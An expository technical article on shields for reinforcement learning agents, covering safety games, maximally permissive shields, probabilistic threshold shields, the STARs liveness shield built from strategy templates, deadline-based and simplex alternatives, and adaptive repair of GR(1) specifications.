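# Shields for learning agents beyond safety, full observation, finite states and a single agent

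## What a shield is and which assumptions the extensions drop

A shield is a program that checks each action a decision-making system proposes against a formal specification, a precise statement of what must or must not happen, and blocks or replaces any action that would violate it. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the specification and a model of the environment, without examining the system itself, which may be a neural network too complicated to analyse. The shield is far simpler, often just a table, and a proof about it holds whatever the network does.

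The idea comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) deals with circuits too complex to verify in full. Its first example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but only three rules are critical. The two roads never have green together, both turn red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. A shield built from these rules alone monitors the controller's output and corrects any violation in the same instant. Bloem and colleagues' software built such a shield in a fraction of a second. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to drone missions that a human operator plans. If the operator orders the drone to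 loiter in a restricted zone that it must leave within two time steps, the shield overwrites the order and sends the drone out.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended shields to learning agents. It appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, and most work on shields since then concerns such agents.

### Reinforcement learning and its model

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the learning program) interacts with an environment (everything the program acts on) in discrete time steps. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent tries to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that earns as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ +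 γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The learner does not know the probabilities at first, so it has to try actions out.

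A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions, some of which may be unsafe. Penalizing unsafe actions doesn't fully prevent them during training, because the agent has to incur a penalty before it can learn from it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a review by several of the developers of shielding, adds that penalties don't guarantee safety after training either, when the agent chooses the actions it has learned are best.

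### Pre-shields and post-shields

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then passes it on if it is safe or replaces it with a safe one if it is not.

Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, known as a mask. Several popular algorithms have masked versions, but a pre-shield is hard to add to an algorithm without one. A post-shield works with any algorithm, even with a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, a post-shield complicates learning. If the agent proposes north and the shield executes west, the reward belongs to west, and the designer has to decide what to record for north.

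Alshiekh and colleagues considered two answers. The designer can give north a penalty, so that the agent learns to avoid it without having an accident, but the final policy is not guaranteed to be free of unsafe choices. The designer can instead give north the reward for west, but then the agent may keep proposing north indefinitely because it is never penalized for doing so. Under both schemes, the shield has to stay in place after training. In the same paper, the agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then update its estimates for several actions in a single step. In one test, on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path.

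Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to eventually find the best policy, and they keep this guarantee under a shield, though "best" then means best among the policies the shield permits. The guarantee holds because the shield and the MDP together form a new MDP, and an algorithm that converges on every MDP converges on this one. For this to work, the shield's way of replacing actions must not change over time. The learner must also see the shield's internal state as well as the environment's, unless the environment's state alone determines what the shield does.

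### Safety and liveness

A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning whose continuations all violate it too. "Never collide" is an example, because once the drone has hit a wall, no later behaviour can undo the collision. The class is wider than its name suggests and includes "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" and "reach the target within 30 minutes". The last is a safety property because a run that has not reached the target after 30 minutes can no longer satisfy it.

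Without the deadline, the requirement becomes "eventually reach the target", which is a liveness property. No finite run can violate it, because the drone might still arrive however long it has already flown.

Engineers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Software can translate a safety formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state once the run has broken the rule. Combining the automaton with the model of the environment produces a larger model, in which each state includes both the state of the environment and the state of the automaton. In this combined model, any safety property becomes a requirement that the run never enter certain unsafe states.

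### The safety game

To guarantee safety absolutely, the designer keeps the MDP's list of possible outcomes for each action but discards their probabilities. This gives a two-player game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment, treated as an opponent, chooses any outcome the model allows. The game is called a safety game, and the agent wins if the run never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does.

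The solution works backwards from disaster:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Find each unmarked state in which, for every action open to the agent, the environment has at least one answer that leads to a marked state. Mark these states as well.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new. The marking has then reached a fixed point.
4. The unmarked states are the winning region. In each of them, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region.

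The procedure ends because there are finitely many states to mark, and it takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. The resulting shield never has to block every action, because step 2 would have marked any state that had no action certain to stay in the winning region. If the agent's starting state is marked, no shield with an absolute guarantee exists.

Koenighofer and colleagues apply the procedure to a drone that delivers packages in a city. The city is a grid with numbered columns and lettered rows, and buildings occupy cells 5A and 5B. A wind from the southwest can push the drone off course to the northeast. If the drone moves north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B in calm air and 5B in a gust. The MDP assigns these outcomes probabilities p and 1 − p, while the game allows either outcome without assigning probabilities.

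Cells 5A and 5B, which are buildings, carry a mark from the start. In 4A, the available moves are north and east. North can end in 5B, and east ends in 5A without wind or 5B with it. The wind can therefore force a crash from 4A, so the first round marks 4A even though it contains no building. The review calls such states dangerous, and reserves "unsafe" for the states where the crash happens.

This also restricts moves from the next column. East from 3A may end in 4A, so the shield must forbid that move, two steps before any collision. North from 3A ends in 3B or 4B, so as long as neither cell is marked, north remains available and 3A is safe. On the review's map, the marking covers three layers of cells, from which the wind can force a crash in one, two and three steps respectively.

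A shield can use the same foresight to enforce rules about timing. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each change. The game for this tank has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. That threshold is not in the specification but follows from the rules, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 94 litres to its limit.

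A shield's guarantee depends on its model. The model may be coarse, with a few abstract states covering infinitely many real situations, but it has to include everything the environment might do. If the environment does something the model excludes, the guarantee lapses from that moment. The review adds another limit, which is that a shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognised the obstacle. Even when the model is correct, coarseness can make the shield block safe actions, because it guards against outcomes that the model permits but that never occur in reality. Such a shield is called conservative.

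### Another agent as an adversary

The environment player can represent another agent as well as wind. In one of the review's demonstrations, a second drone flies over the same grid and is modelled as actively trying to collide with the first. The shield's guarantee therefore holds whatever the second drone intends, and the designer doesn't have to predict its behaviour.

Over five training runs, the shielded agent never had a collision, and it learned to deliver its package in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the other drone and reached a similar reward, but only after many accidents. The shielded agent learned faster because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was evading the other drone.

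Alshiekh and colleagues saw the same speed-up in grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield that managed a submarine's oxygen prevented all violations but did not change learning performance. These are small or simulated problems, and the review warns that a restrictive shield can also slow learning, because the agent cannot learn from states it never visits. Shields often speed up learning, but no theorem guarantees this, and the safety guarantee does not depend on it.

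Assuming an adversary makes the shield cautious. It will keep the drone well away from even a harmless neighbour, and in a tight space the assumed adversary may be able to force a crash from every state, which leaves no winning region.

### Why there is a single most permissive shield

A shield can easily be safe but useless for learning, for example if it replaces every action with the next move of one safe flight plan. A good shield interferes as little as possible. In a safety game, the shield that interferes least is the maximally permissive one, which allows every action that any correct shield would allow. Every safety game that the agent can win has exactly one such shield.

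The proof takes the union of all correct shields. A shield is correct if, from any winning state, it always allows at least one action and every run under it stays safe. The union allows an action in a state whenever at least one correct shield allows it there.

Suppose the run is in a winning state and the union allows some action. Then at least one correct shield allows that action. That shield can keep the agent safe forever after each possible outcome, so each outcome is also a winning state. At the next step, the union may allow an action because a different correct shield allows it, but that shield is also correct from every winning state, so the same argument applies. The agent therefore never leaves the winning region, which contains no unsafe state, even if it follows a different shield at every step. This makes the union correct, and no correct shield allows more than it does. It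 is the only such shield, because any two would each have to allow everything the other allows, so they would be identical.

The union is also the shield that step 4 of the procedure produces. An action whose outcomes all lie in the winning region belongs to some correct shield, for instance one that allows this action and then follows a winning strategy.

The argument assumes that any violation happens at a particular step, so it fails for liveness properties, where an agent that keeps switching between two good plans may never finish either.

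Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis from Graz, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), traces the result to work by Thomas in 1995 and notes that the maximally permissive shield needs no memory, since the current state of the game determines the allowed actions. The thesis also defines "as little interference as possible" precisely. The maximally permissive shield overrules an agent only in situations where every other correct shield would also overrule it, and it never overrules an agent that is already safe on its own. Two post-shields can both be optimal in this sense and still substitute different safe actions. Because luck does not guarantee safety, the shield still overrules an agent that would leave the winning region and happen to stay safe.

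### Allowing a small risk

When guarding against the worst case is too strict, designers use probabilities instead. A threshold shield allows an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most a chosen limit ε, assuming the agent acts as cautiously as possible after that action. The limit applies to each step separately, so an agent that keeps taking small permitted risks can accumulate a total risk well above ε.

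Koenighofer and colleagues tried such shields on a grid where the wind has a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone, with h set to 20 steps. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With limits of 3 and 5 per cent, the drone still used the gap but stayed slightly further from the walls, while with a limit of zero it took a long detour around the building. The agent learned faster and earned higher reward with either of the two nonzero limits than with a limit of zero or no shield.

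### Tools for ordinary shields in 2026

For years, usable software for shielding lagged behind the theory. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe Tempest, which to their knowledge is the only available program that computes shields for probabilistic models. Until recently, its users had to parse a table of results by hand and write their own code to connect it to a learning algorithm. Pranger and Könighofer's new Python library, TempestPy, does both for them. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property, a risk limit and a function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the model. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then wraps the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield. It works through Gymnasium, an interface that much reinforcement learning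 software uses, and handles both MDPs and games that combine chance with adversaries.

Writing the model is still the laborious part, but the software generates it automatically for one family of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile patrols. In one test, the agent moved beside a pool of lava and slipped with probability 0.1. Shields with limits of 0.01 and 0.001 kept accidents rare from the start. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrol on a fixed route. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the patrol. The agent reached the goal reliably with a shield that had a limit of zero and was computed as though the patrol were trying to catch the agent.

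When no action meets the limit, TempestPy's pre-shield permits the least risky ones, so the chosen limit no longer holds in those states. TempestPy also lists the model's states one by one, which confines it to small models. The review mentions shielding methods that handle environments with billions of states, but shielding one that large requires first removing from the model every feature that doesn't affect safety.

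Shields are also hard for people to read, as automatically generated output tends to be. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) generate decision trees at runtime that explain why the shield allows some actions in the current situation and forbids others. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. Rieder and colleagues argue that trust in a system requires this kind of insight as well as the shield's guarantee.

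### The four assumptions

The construction assumes that the specification is a safety property, the shield observes the full state, there are finitely many states, and there is only one agent.

If the specification is a liveness property, there is never a step at which the shield clearly has to act. A drone that has circled for hours could still reach its target, so any intervention might be premature. If the shield observes only part of the state, it cannot distinguish between some situations, and an action that is safe in one may cause a crash in another. If there are infinitely many states, as when a position is a real number, the backward marking can no longer visit them one at a time and may never reach a fixed point. If there are several agents, the shield has to check joint actions (one action for each agent, taken at the same time step), whose number grows exponentially with the number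 of agents. The alternative is to give each agent its own shield, which must then evaluate an action without information about what the other agents are about to do.

Treating teammates as adversaries only partly solves this last difficulty. Each agent then guards against moves its partners would never make, so two drones that meet in a narrow street may each have no safe action left.

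## Enforcing liveness with strategy templates: the STARs shield

Suppose an agent in state s can either wait, which leaves it in s, or go to a goal state g and stay there. The specification is "eventually reach g". For every number k, the strategy "wait k times, then go" reaches g, so a shield that enforces any one of these strategies is correct. But at every step, at least one of the strategies prescribes waiting. The union of these shields therefore always lets the agent wait, and the agent may never reach g.

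The union is therefore not a correct shield here, although it would be for a safety property. Liveness properties in general have no maximally permissive shield. In the example, a correct shield has to forbid waiting after some number of steps, but a shield that forbids it one step later is also correct and more permissive.

The example also shows why interventions are hard to time. The agent can still go, however long it has waited. Koenighofer and colleagues note that this problem disappears if the agent is sure to keep trying every allowed action. The shield then only has to stop the agent from losing the ability to reach the goal, for example by draining its battery. Without that assumption, the shield must eventually force particular actions, and one way to decide when is to assign a penalty to each intervention. The STARs shield instead raises the probability of useful actions step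 by step.

### Objectives on infinite runs

"Eventually reach g" and "never collide" are both ω-regular (omega-regular) objectives. An objective is ω-regular if a finite automaton that reads infinite runs can tell the runs that satisfy it from those that do not. The class includes everything that linear temporal logic can express. Three forms of objective matter here:

- A Büchi objective requires the run to visit a given set of states I infinitely often, as in "keep returning to the charging station".
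- A co-Büchi objective requires the run to stay in I forever from some point on, as in "sooner or later, stop using the corridor for good".
- A parity objective gives each state a number, called its colour. A run satisfies the objective if the highest colour it visits infinitely often is even.

Parity objectives include Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. To express a Büchi objective, a designer gives the states in I colour 2 and all others colour 1. For a co-Büchi objective, the states in I get colour 0 instead. A designer can turn any ω-regular objective into a parity objective by combining the model with an automaton, which usually enlarges the set of states. "Eventually reach g" is a Büchi objective if the agent never leaves g, because it then visits g infinitely often once it gets there.

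### Strategy templates

A list of allowed actions cannot separate "wait a long time, then go" from "wait forever". A condition on the whole infinite run can, and Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, found a compact form for such conditions. They work with a game graph in which the agent moves at some states and the environment at others. A strategy template attaches conditions to the agent's edges:

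- The agent never takes an unsafe edge.
- The agent takes each co-live edge only finitely often.
- If the run infinitely often visits a state where an edge of a live-group starts, the agent infinitely often takes some edge of that group.

In the example, the template is a single live-group containing only "go". Every strategy of the form "wait k times, then go" follows this template, and waiting forever violates it.

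An algorithm computes the template for a Büchi objective by working outwards from the goal set I:

1. Find the winning region with a standard algorithm for Büchi games. Mark every edge by which the agent could leave it as unsafe, and discard the rest of the graph.
2. Start with the set I. Add every state whose moves all lead into the set, whoever makes them, and repeat this until nothing new turns up.
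3. Find the remaining states where the agent can choose a move into the set. These moves form one live-group. Add the states to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set covers the winning region.

The result is a series of layers around the goal, each with a live-group that leads one layer inwards. An infinite run in a finite region must visit some layer infinitely often. By the condition on that layer's live-group, it also visits the next layer inwards infinitely often, and so on until it reaches I.

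For a co-Büchi objective, the algorithm marks as co-live the edges that lead away from I or delay the agent's return to it. For a parity objective, a recursive algorithm handles the highest colour first and collects live-groups and co-live edges as it goes. In each case, the worst-case running time is the same as for the standard algorithm that finds a single winning strategy. With n states and m edges, this time is proportional to m for safety objectives and to n × m for Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. For parity objectives, it grows exponentially with the number of colours.

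A program can follow a finished template simply by deleting the unsafe and co-live edges and rotating through the rest. This works because every state in the winning region keeps at least one edge after the deletion, and wherever a live-group applies, at least one of its edges remains too.

Templates for safety objectives are maximally permissive, but templates with live-groups can exclude winning strategies. In an example from Anand and colleagues, the agent must visit state d infinitely often. From state a, it can move directly to d or to b, where the environment sends it either to d or back to a. From d, the agent returns to a. One winning strategy tries b first and takes the direct edge only if the environment has just sent the agent back. If the environment always chooses d, the agent visits d in every round but never takes the direct edge. That edge is the template's only live-group,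 so the strategy violates the template even though it meets the objective. Other researchers have built richer templates that capture every winning strategy, but these take longer to compute and lose many solutions when a designer combines several objectives.

Anand and colleagues designed their templates for such combinations. To enforce two objectives, the designer computes a template for each and imposes both. The templates can conflict, for example when one requires the agent to keep using an edge that the other requires it to stop using. The algorithm then also requires that the run eventually stop visiting the affected states, and it recomputes the templates. This method can miss existing solutions, but it found the complete winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games that Anand and colleagues tried.

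The construction assumes that the players take turns. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends it to games in which both players move simultaneously. The agent may then not know which of its actions will bring progress, because that depends on the opponent's choice. In that case, only a randomised strategy can ensure progress, and it must give positive probability to every action that would help against some choice by the opponent.

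### How STARs blends the policy with the template

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield from strategy templates, called STARs for "Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields". It is a post-shield for policies that assign a probability to each action, the kind most modern learning algorithms produce. To build it, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, the rewards or the inner workings of the policy.

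The shield keeps a counter for each co-live action and each live-group. In every state, it takes the probability μ(a) that the policy gives to each action a and computes a score:

- An unsafe action scores 0.
- A co-live action scores μ(a) − γ × (the number of times the agent has taken it so far).
- An action in a live-group scores μ(a) + γ × (the number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last took an action from the group).
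- Any other action keeps the score μ(a).

The shield then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. Next it removes every action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ, rescales again and samples an action from the resulting distribution. The enforcement parameter γ is unrelated to the discount factor γ of reinforcement learning. The shield changes the policy slowly when γ is close to 0 and abruptly when it is close to 1. It depends on the past only through the counters, so it needs very little memory.

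If a policy in state s waits with probability 0.99 and goes with probability 0.01, an agent without a shield needs 1/0.01 = 100 steps on average to reach g. With STARs and γ = 0.1, the counter is 1 after one wait, so "go" scores 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 and "wait" still scores 0.99. Rescaling gives "go" a probability of 0.11/1.10 = 0.1. This probability keeps rising with the counter and passes one half after ten waits, which reduces the average to about 5 steps. With γ = 0.001, the average is about 32 steps.

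The score of a co-live action falls in the same way, by γ with each use, so with γ = 0.1 the agent can take a co-live action at most ten times. If the policy puts all its probability on an unsafe action, every score is zero and the shield has nothing to rescale. To prevent this, the designer first adds a tiny probability to every action.

An operator can change γ while the system runs, for instance by raising it when a robot's battery is low and it has to reach a charger. The objective can change too. For a new goal, the program computes one more template and combines it with the old ones. If an actuator fails permanently, the program marks the lost action as unsafe. A new objective could shrink the winning region and leave the agent outside it. Anand and colleagues argue that this is rare for robots that have to visit places, because most robots can retrace their path and so reach every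 relevant place from any safe position.

### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem comes in two versions. For a sure guarantee, the designer treats random outcomes as an opponent's choices, as in a safety game, and every run that starts in the winning region satisfies the objective. For an almost-sure guarantee, the outcomes stay random, and a run satisfies the objective with probability 1. The proof covers each part of the template. Unsafe actions have probability zero, and co-live actions reach zero after at most about 1/γ uses. If the agent keeps choosing actions outside a live-group, the counter grows until the probability of every such action has dropped to θ or below. The shield then removes those actions, so the agent has to take one from the group.

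Minimal interference is harder to define for liveness, because a shield cannot wait for proof that it has to act. Anand and colleagues instead prove two results. First, for any length l and tolerance ε, γ and θ can be chosen so that every run of length l that could still satisfy the objective loses less than ε of its probability under the shield. The choice depends on l, so a shield that barely changes the first hundred steps may still change the first million considerably. Second, over the whole infinite run, the average difference between the shielded and original action probabilities can be made arbitrarily small if the template contains only live-groups. This fails with unsafe or co-live actions, because the shield has to remove them permanently even if the policy uses them all the time.

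The theorems on reward assume that the policy is already optimal and bound how much reward it loses under the shield. They also assume that every state belongs to the winning region, which a designer can arrange by training the policy under an ordinary safety shield. When rewards are discounted, suitable values of γ and θ keep the loss below any chosen ε, because rewards after a finite initial part of the run contribute little to the total.

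For average reward over an infinite run, the winning region must also be strongly connected, meaning that the agent can get from any state in it to any other. Suppose a robot earns its reward on one side of a one-way door and has its goal on the other. Any shield that enforces the goal must send the robot through the door, and it then earns no more reward, whatever the value of γ. In a strongly connected region, the robot can visit the goal and return, and a small γ makes these trips so rare that they barely lower the average reward. This theorem covers Büchi objectives. For parity objectives, the agent must also be able to force a visit to a higher even colour from every state with an odd colour.

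### The experiments

In a strongly connected winning region, any policy that gives some probability to every action already satisfies a Büchi objective almost surely, because it visits every state infinitely often. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an unshielded policy visits the goal extremely rarely in practice and that the shield makes visits more frequent. They therefore compare STARs with a naive method that makes all the policy's choices slightly more random.

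The main benchmark, FactoryBot, has a robot moving through a grid with randomly placed walls. The robot follows a policy trained to maximise average reward, and the shield has to make it visit a separate goal region infinitely often. The tests used 383 grids, from 5 by 5 to 13 by 13 cells. In 194 of them, the distance between the rewards and the goal region was 10 to 20 per cent of the grid's side length, and in the other 189 it was 70 to 90 per cent. Each test ran for 100,000 steps from a random starting cell.

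As γ rose from 0.001 to 1, the robot visited the goal region more often and collected less reward. Both effects were stronger on grids where the rewards were far from the goal region, since each trip there kept the robot away from them for longer. At a similar average reward, the robot visited the goal region much more often with STARs than with the naive method, under which visits stayed very rare however much reward the robot gave up. The templates led the robot directly to the goal, whereas the naive robot found it only by wandering into it. Anand and colleagues did not test STARs against the most similar earlier liveness shield because its software is not public, so the results show an advantage only over random exploration.

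The conference version of the paper, by Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), also tests how the shield scales. In the video game Overcooked, two agents prepare soups together, and the shield must ensure that they keep producing soups that meet an additional recipe. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing the shield for the largest graph took about an hour on a 32-core machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. A designer has to do this only once before deployment.

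The conference version also reports results for LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The state has eight continuous dimensions, too many for an exact finite model. The researchers trained a policy to land safely anywhere, then computed a shield from a 60 by 60 grid of positions. The grid model assumes that each thruster command moves the craft by exactly one cell, which is false, so the theorems don't apply. Over 200 random starts, the craft landed on the pad in 10.5 per cent of cases without a shield, 31 per cent with a shield for safety alone and 87 per cent with STARs. Landing on the pad took 5,868 steps on average without a shield, 8,082 with the safety shield and 4,650 with STARs. This is good evidence that a crude model can be enough to steer a trained policy towards a goal.

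### What a guarantee without a deadline is worth

"Almost surely, eventually" sets no time limit. In the example with states s and g, a policy that moves to g with probability one in a million at each step also reaches g almost surely, but it takes a million steps on average, which is more than eleven days at one step per second. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the chance that the agent is still waiting after 50 steps from about 60 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. An engineer would care about this difference, but the specification holds with probability 1 in both cases.

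The sure version of STARs imposes a deadline that is not in the specification. Anand and colleagues prove that, for templates that contain only live-groups, no group's counter exceeds (1/θ − 1)/γ, or 1 if that is larger. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.001, the agent must therefore take "go" after at most 9,990 visits to s. That is about two thousand times the average wait, which is about 5 steps. The limit applies separately to each layer around the goal, and an agent that has moved one layer inwards may drift out again. The proven bound on the time between visits to the goal therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers.

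The same two parameters also govern how closely the shielded agent follows its original policy. The theorem on average interference holds for sufficiently small γ and θ, but small values push the deadline back. The bound in the proof contains the factor 1/(1 − m)², where m is the highest probability with which the policy passes over a live-group. A policy that goes with probability 0.01 has m = 0.99, which makes the factor 10,000. Suppose g leads back to s, so the agent must make the trip repeatedly, and the designer wants a proven average difference below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With θ = 0.001, γ must then be below about five millionths, and the deadline is about 200 million visits. The bound is loose and a real system would do much better, but a designer who needs both properties will have to rely on measurements like those made in FactoryBot.

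### Replacing liveness with a deadline

Alternatively, the designer can write the deadline into the specification. "Reach g within 50 steps" is a safety property, so the methods for safety games apply to it. The designer adds a countdown to the model, so that each state records both the agent's position and the number of steps left. Being in s with no steps left is now unsafe. Under the backward marking for safety games, an agent in s must go when one step is left, but may wait when two or more are left. The maximally permissive shield therefore exists again, and it lets the agent wait 49 times before forcing it to go.

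*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) applies this conversion to physical systems with continuous motion, including a self-driving car on a race track. A simplex architecture, like a post-shield, overrides an untrusted controller. It switches to a simple, verified baseline controller whenever the system is about to leave the recoverable region, the states from which the baseline controller provably meets the specification.

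Earlier work on this architecture enforced only rules that must hold at every moment. Maderbacher and colleagues add rules of the form "reach φ within time t" and "whenever ψ occurs, φ follows within time t", where φ and ψ are conditions on the system's variables. For the second kind, a small automaton starts a clock when ψ occurs and enters an error state if the time runs out before φ occurs. Standard safety methods can then handle the automaton and system together. These methods overestimate where the system might go, so the recoverable region is usually too small. The architecture therefore enlarges the region at runtime. After overruling the untrusted controller, it examines the state the rejected command would have led to, and adds that state to the region if it can prove the baseline controller is safe from there.

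A deadline has its own drawbacks. The countdown can multiply the number of states by the length of the deadline, so a limit of 1,000 steps may turn a model with a million states into one with a billion. The designer also has to choose the length. If it is too short, the agent cannot meet the deadline from some states, which then fall outside the winning region. If it is long, the shield lets an agent that keeps waiting do so until the last possible moment and then takes over completely, whereas STARs starts to nudge the agent after the first wait.

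Random failures can make a deadline impossible to guarantee. Suppose that "go" fails one time in ten and leaves the agent in s. An agent that keeps trying reaches g almost surely, and the probability of ten failures in a row is only one in ten billion. But a safety game treats chance as an opponent that can make every attempt fail, so the shield cannot guarantee any deadline. The designer can accept a small risk of missing the deadline, as threshold shields do for collisions, or drop the deadline and settle for the almost-sure version of STARs. Neither option works if a real opponent can block the way to g forever. The shield can then enforce the goal only under an assumption about how the environment behaves.

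## Keeping liveness when the environment breaks its assumptions: repairing GR(1) specifications

Suppose a mine keeps filling with water and a pump has to lower the level repeatedly. The pump must stay off just after methane is detected, because running it could cause an explosion. If the methane never clears, the pump can never run, and the water may stay high forever. A shield can therefore enforce this goal only under the assumption that the methane clears often enough.

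### Assumptions and guarantees

GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a class of specifications for such conditional goals. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give it the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so GF p means that p holds infinitely often. In a GR(1) specification, if each of the conditions p₁ to pₘ holds infinitely often, then each of q₁ to qₙ must too. The p conditions are assumptions about the environment, and the q conditions are guarantees the system must provide. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can also include rules about the initial state and about single steps, which are safety properties.

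In the mine, the environment controls the variables "highwater" and "methane", and the system controls "pump". With X for "in the next step", the goal is

GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane) → GF ¬highwater.

In words, if two methane-free steps in a row occur infinitely often, the water must drop below the danger level infinitely often. The system also guarantees that the pump is off in the step after any methane, G(methane → X ¬pump), and the environment is assumed to let two consecutive steps of pumping lower the water. The system can then meet the goal by pumping after each pair of methane-free steps.

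GR(1) is popular because it can be solved efficiently. Constructing a controller from a general linear temporal logic formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues' algorithm takes on the order of m × n × N² operations for a GR(1) specification with m assumptions, n goals and N states. Each operation handles a whole set of states at once.

The algorithm finds the winning region with three nested loops. For each goal, it works outwards from the states where the goal holds and collects those from which the system can force a visit. It also collects states from which the system can ensure that the run either moves closer to the goal or stays forever among states where one of the assumed conditions is false. It then discards every state missing from at least one goal's collection, and repeats until nothing changes.

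### What staying in the winning region secures

In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) derive a shield from this region much as in a safety game. The shield allows an action if it obeys the system's one-step rules and keeps the run in the winning region. As long as the environment satisfies the assumptions, the agent always has an allowed action, and some strategy still meets the goals from every state it visits. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues state that the shield does not make the agent follow such a strategy.

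In the mine example, every state is winning, because the system can always start pumping after the next pair of methane-free steps. The shield therefore blocks only pumping right after methane. An agent that has to pay for electricity could leave the pump off forever, and the shield would never intervene. The shield does prevent irreversible mistakes, such as driving through a one-way door that cuts the agent off from its goal. With this shield, whether the agent pursues the goal depends on its reward, whereas the strategy templates of Anand and colleagues push it towards the goal.

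A shield can even let an agent make its goal unreachable. Suppose a robot must keep delivering parcels through a door, under the assumption that the door opens again and again. The specification requires deliveries only if this assumption holds, so the robot can satisfy it by jamming the door shut for good. The jammed state therefore belongs to the winning region, and the shield lets the robot jam the door. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools often produce strategies that prevent an assumption from holding. Their algorithm adds the requirement that the system always leave the environment able to fulfil its recurring assumptions. It needs a fourth nested loop, but its worst-case complexity grows at the same rate.

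### Detecting a violation and repairing the specification

An assumption can also fail without the system's involvement. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) explains that a GR(1) controller must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment satisfies the safety assumptions. Once the environment violates one of these assumptions, the specification no longer constrains the controller.

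Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues' main example is Minepump, a standard benchmark based on the mine. It adds the rule that the pump must be on in the step after high water, G(highwater → X pump), and the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, this rule requires the pump to be on in the next step and the methane rule requires it to be off, so the shield cannot satisfy both.

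The adaptive shield handles this situation as follows:

1. A monitor compares every step with the assumptions. When one fails, the monitor passes the run so far to a repair program.
2. The repair program uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules consistent with given examples. It looks for weaker assumptions that permit the observed run.
3. A synthesis program called Spectra checks whether the system can still meet all its original guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If it can, the guarantees stay as they are.
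4. If it cannot, Spectra produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. The repair program weakens the guarantees until this counter-strategy no longer violates them, and Spectra checks again. This repeats until the specification is realizable.
5. Spectra computes the new winning region, and the shield built from it replaces the old one.

In Minepump, the simplest way to weaken the broken assumption is to delete it. The two pump rules then conflict, so at least one has to change. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues treat methane as the greater danger and weaken the flood rule to G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).

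The monitor can detect only violations that show up in a finite run. The assumption that the methane clears again and again is a liveness property, so no finite run violates it. The method therefore cannot detect when such recurring assumptions fail, and many liveness goals depend on them. The monitor can warn that the methane has not cleared for a long time, but the warning does not immediately trigger a repair. A designer could make the assumption checkable by adding a deadline, for example that the methane clears at least once every hundred steps.

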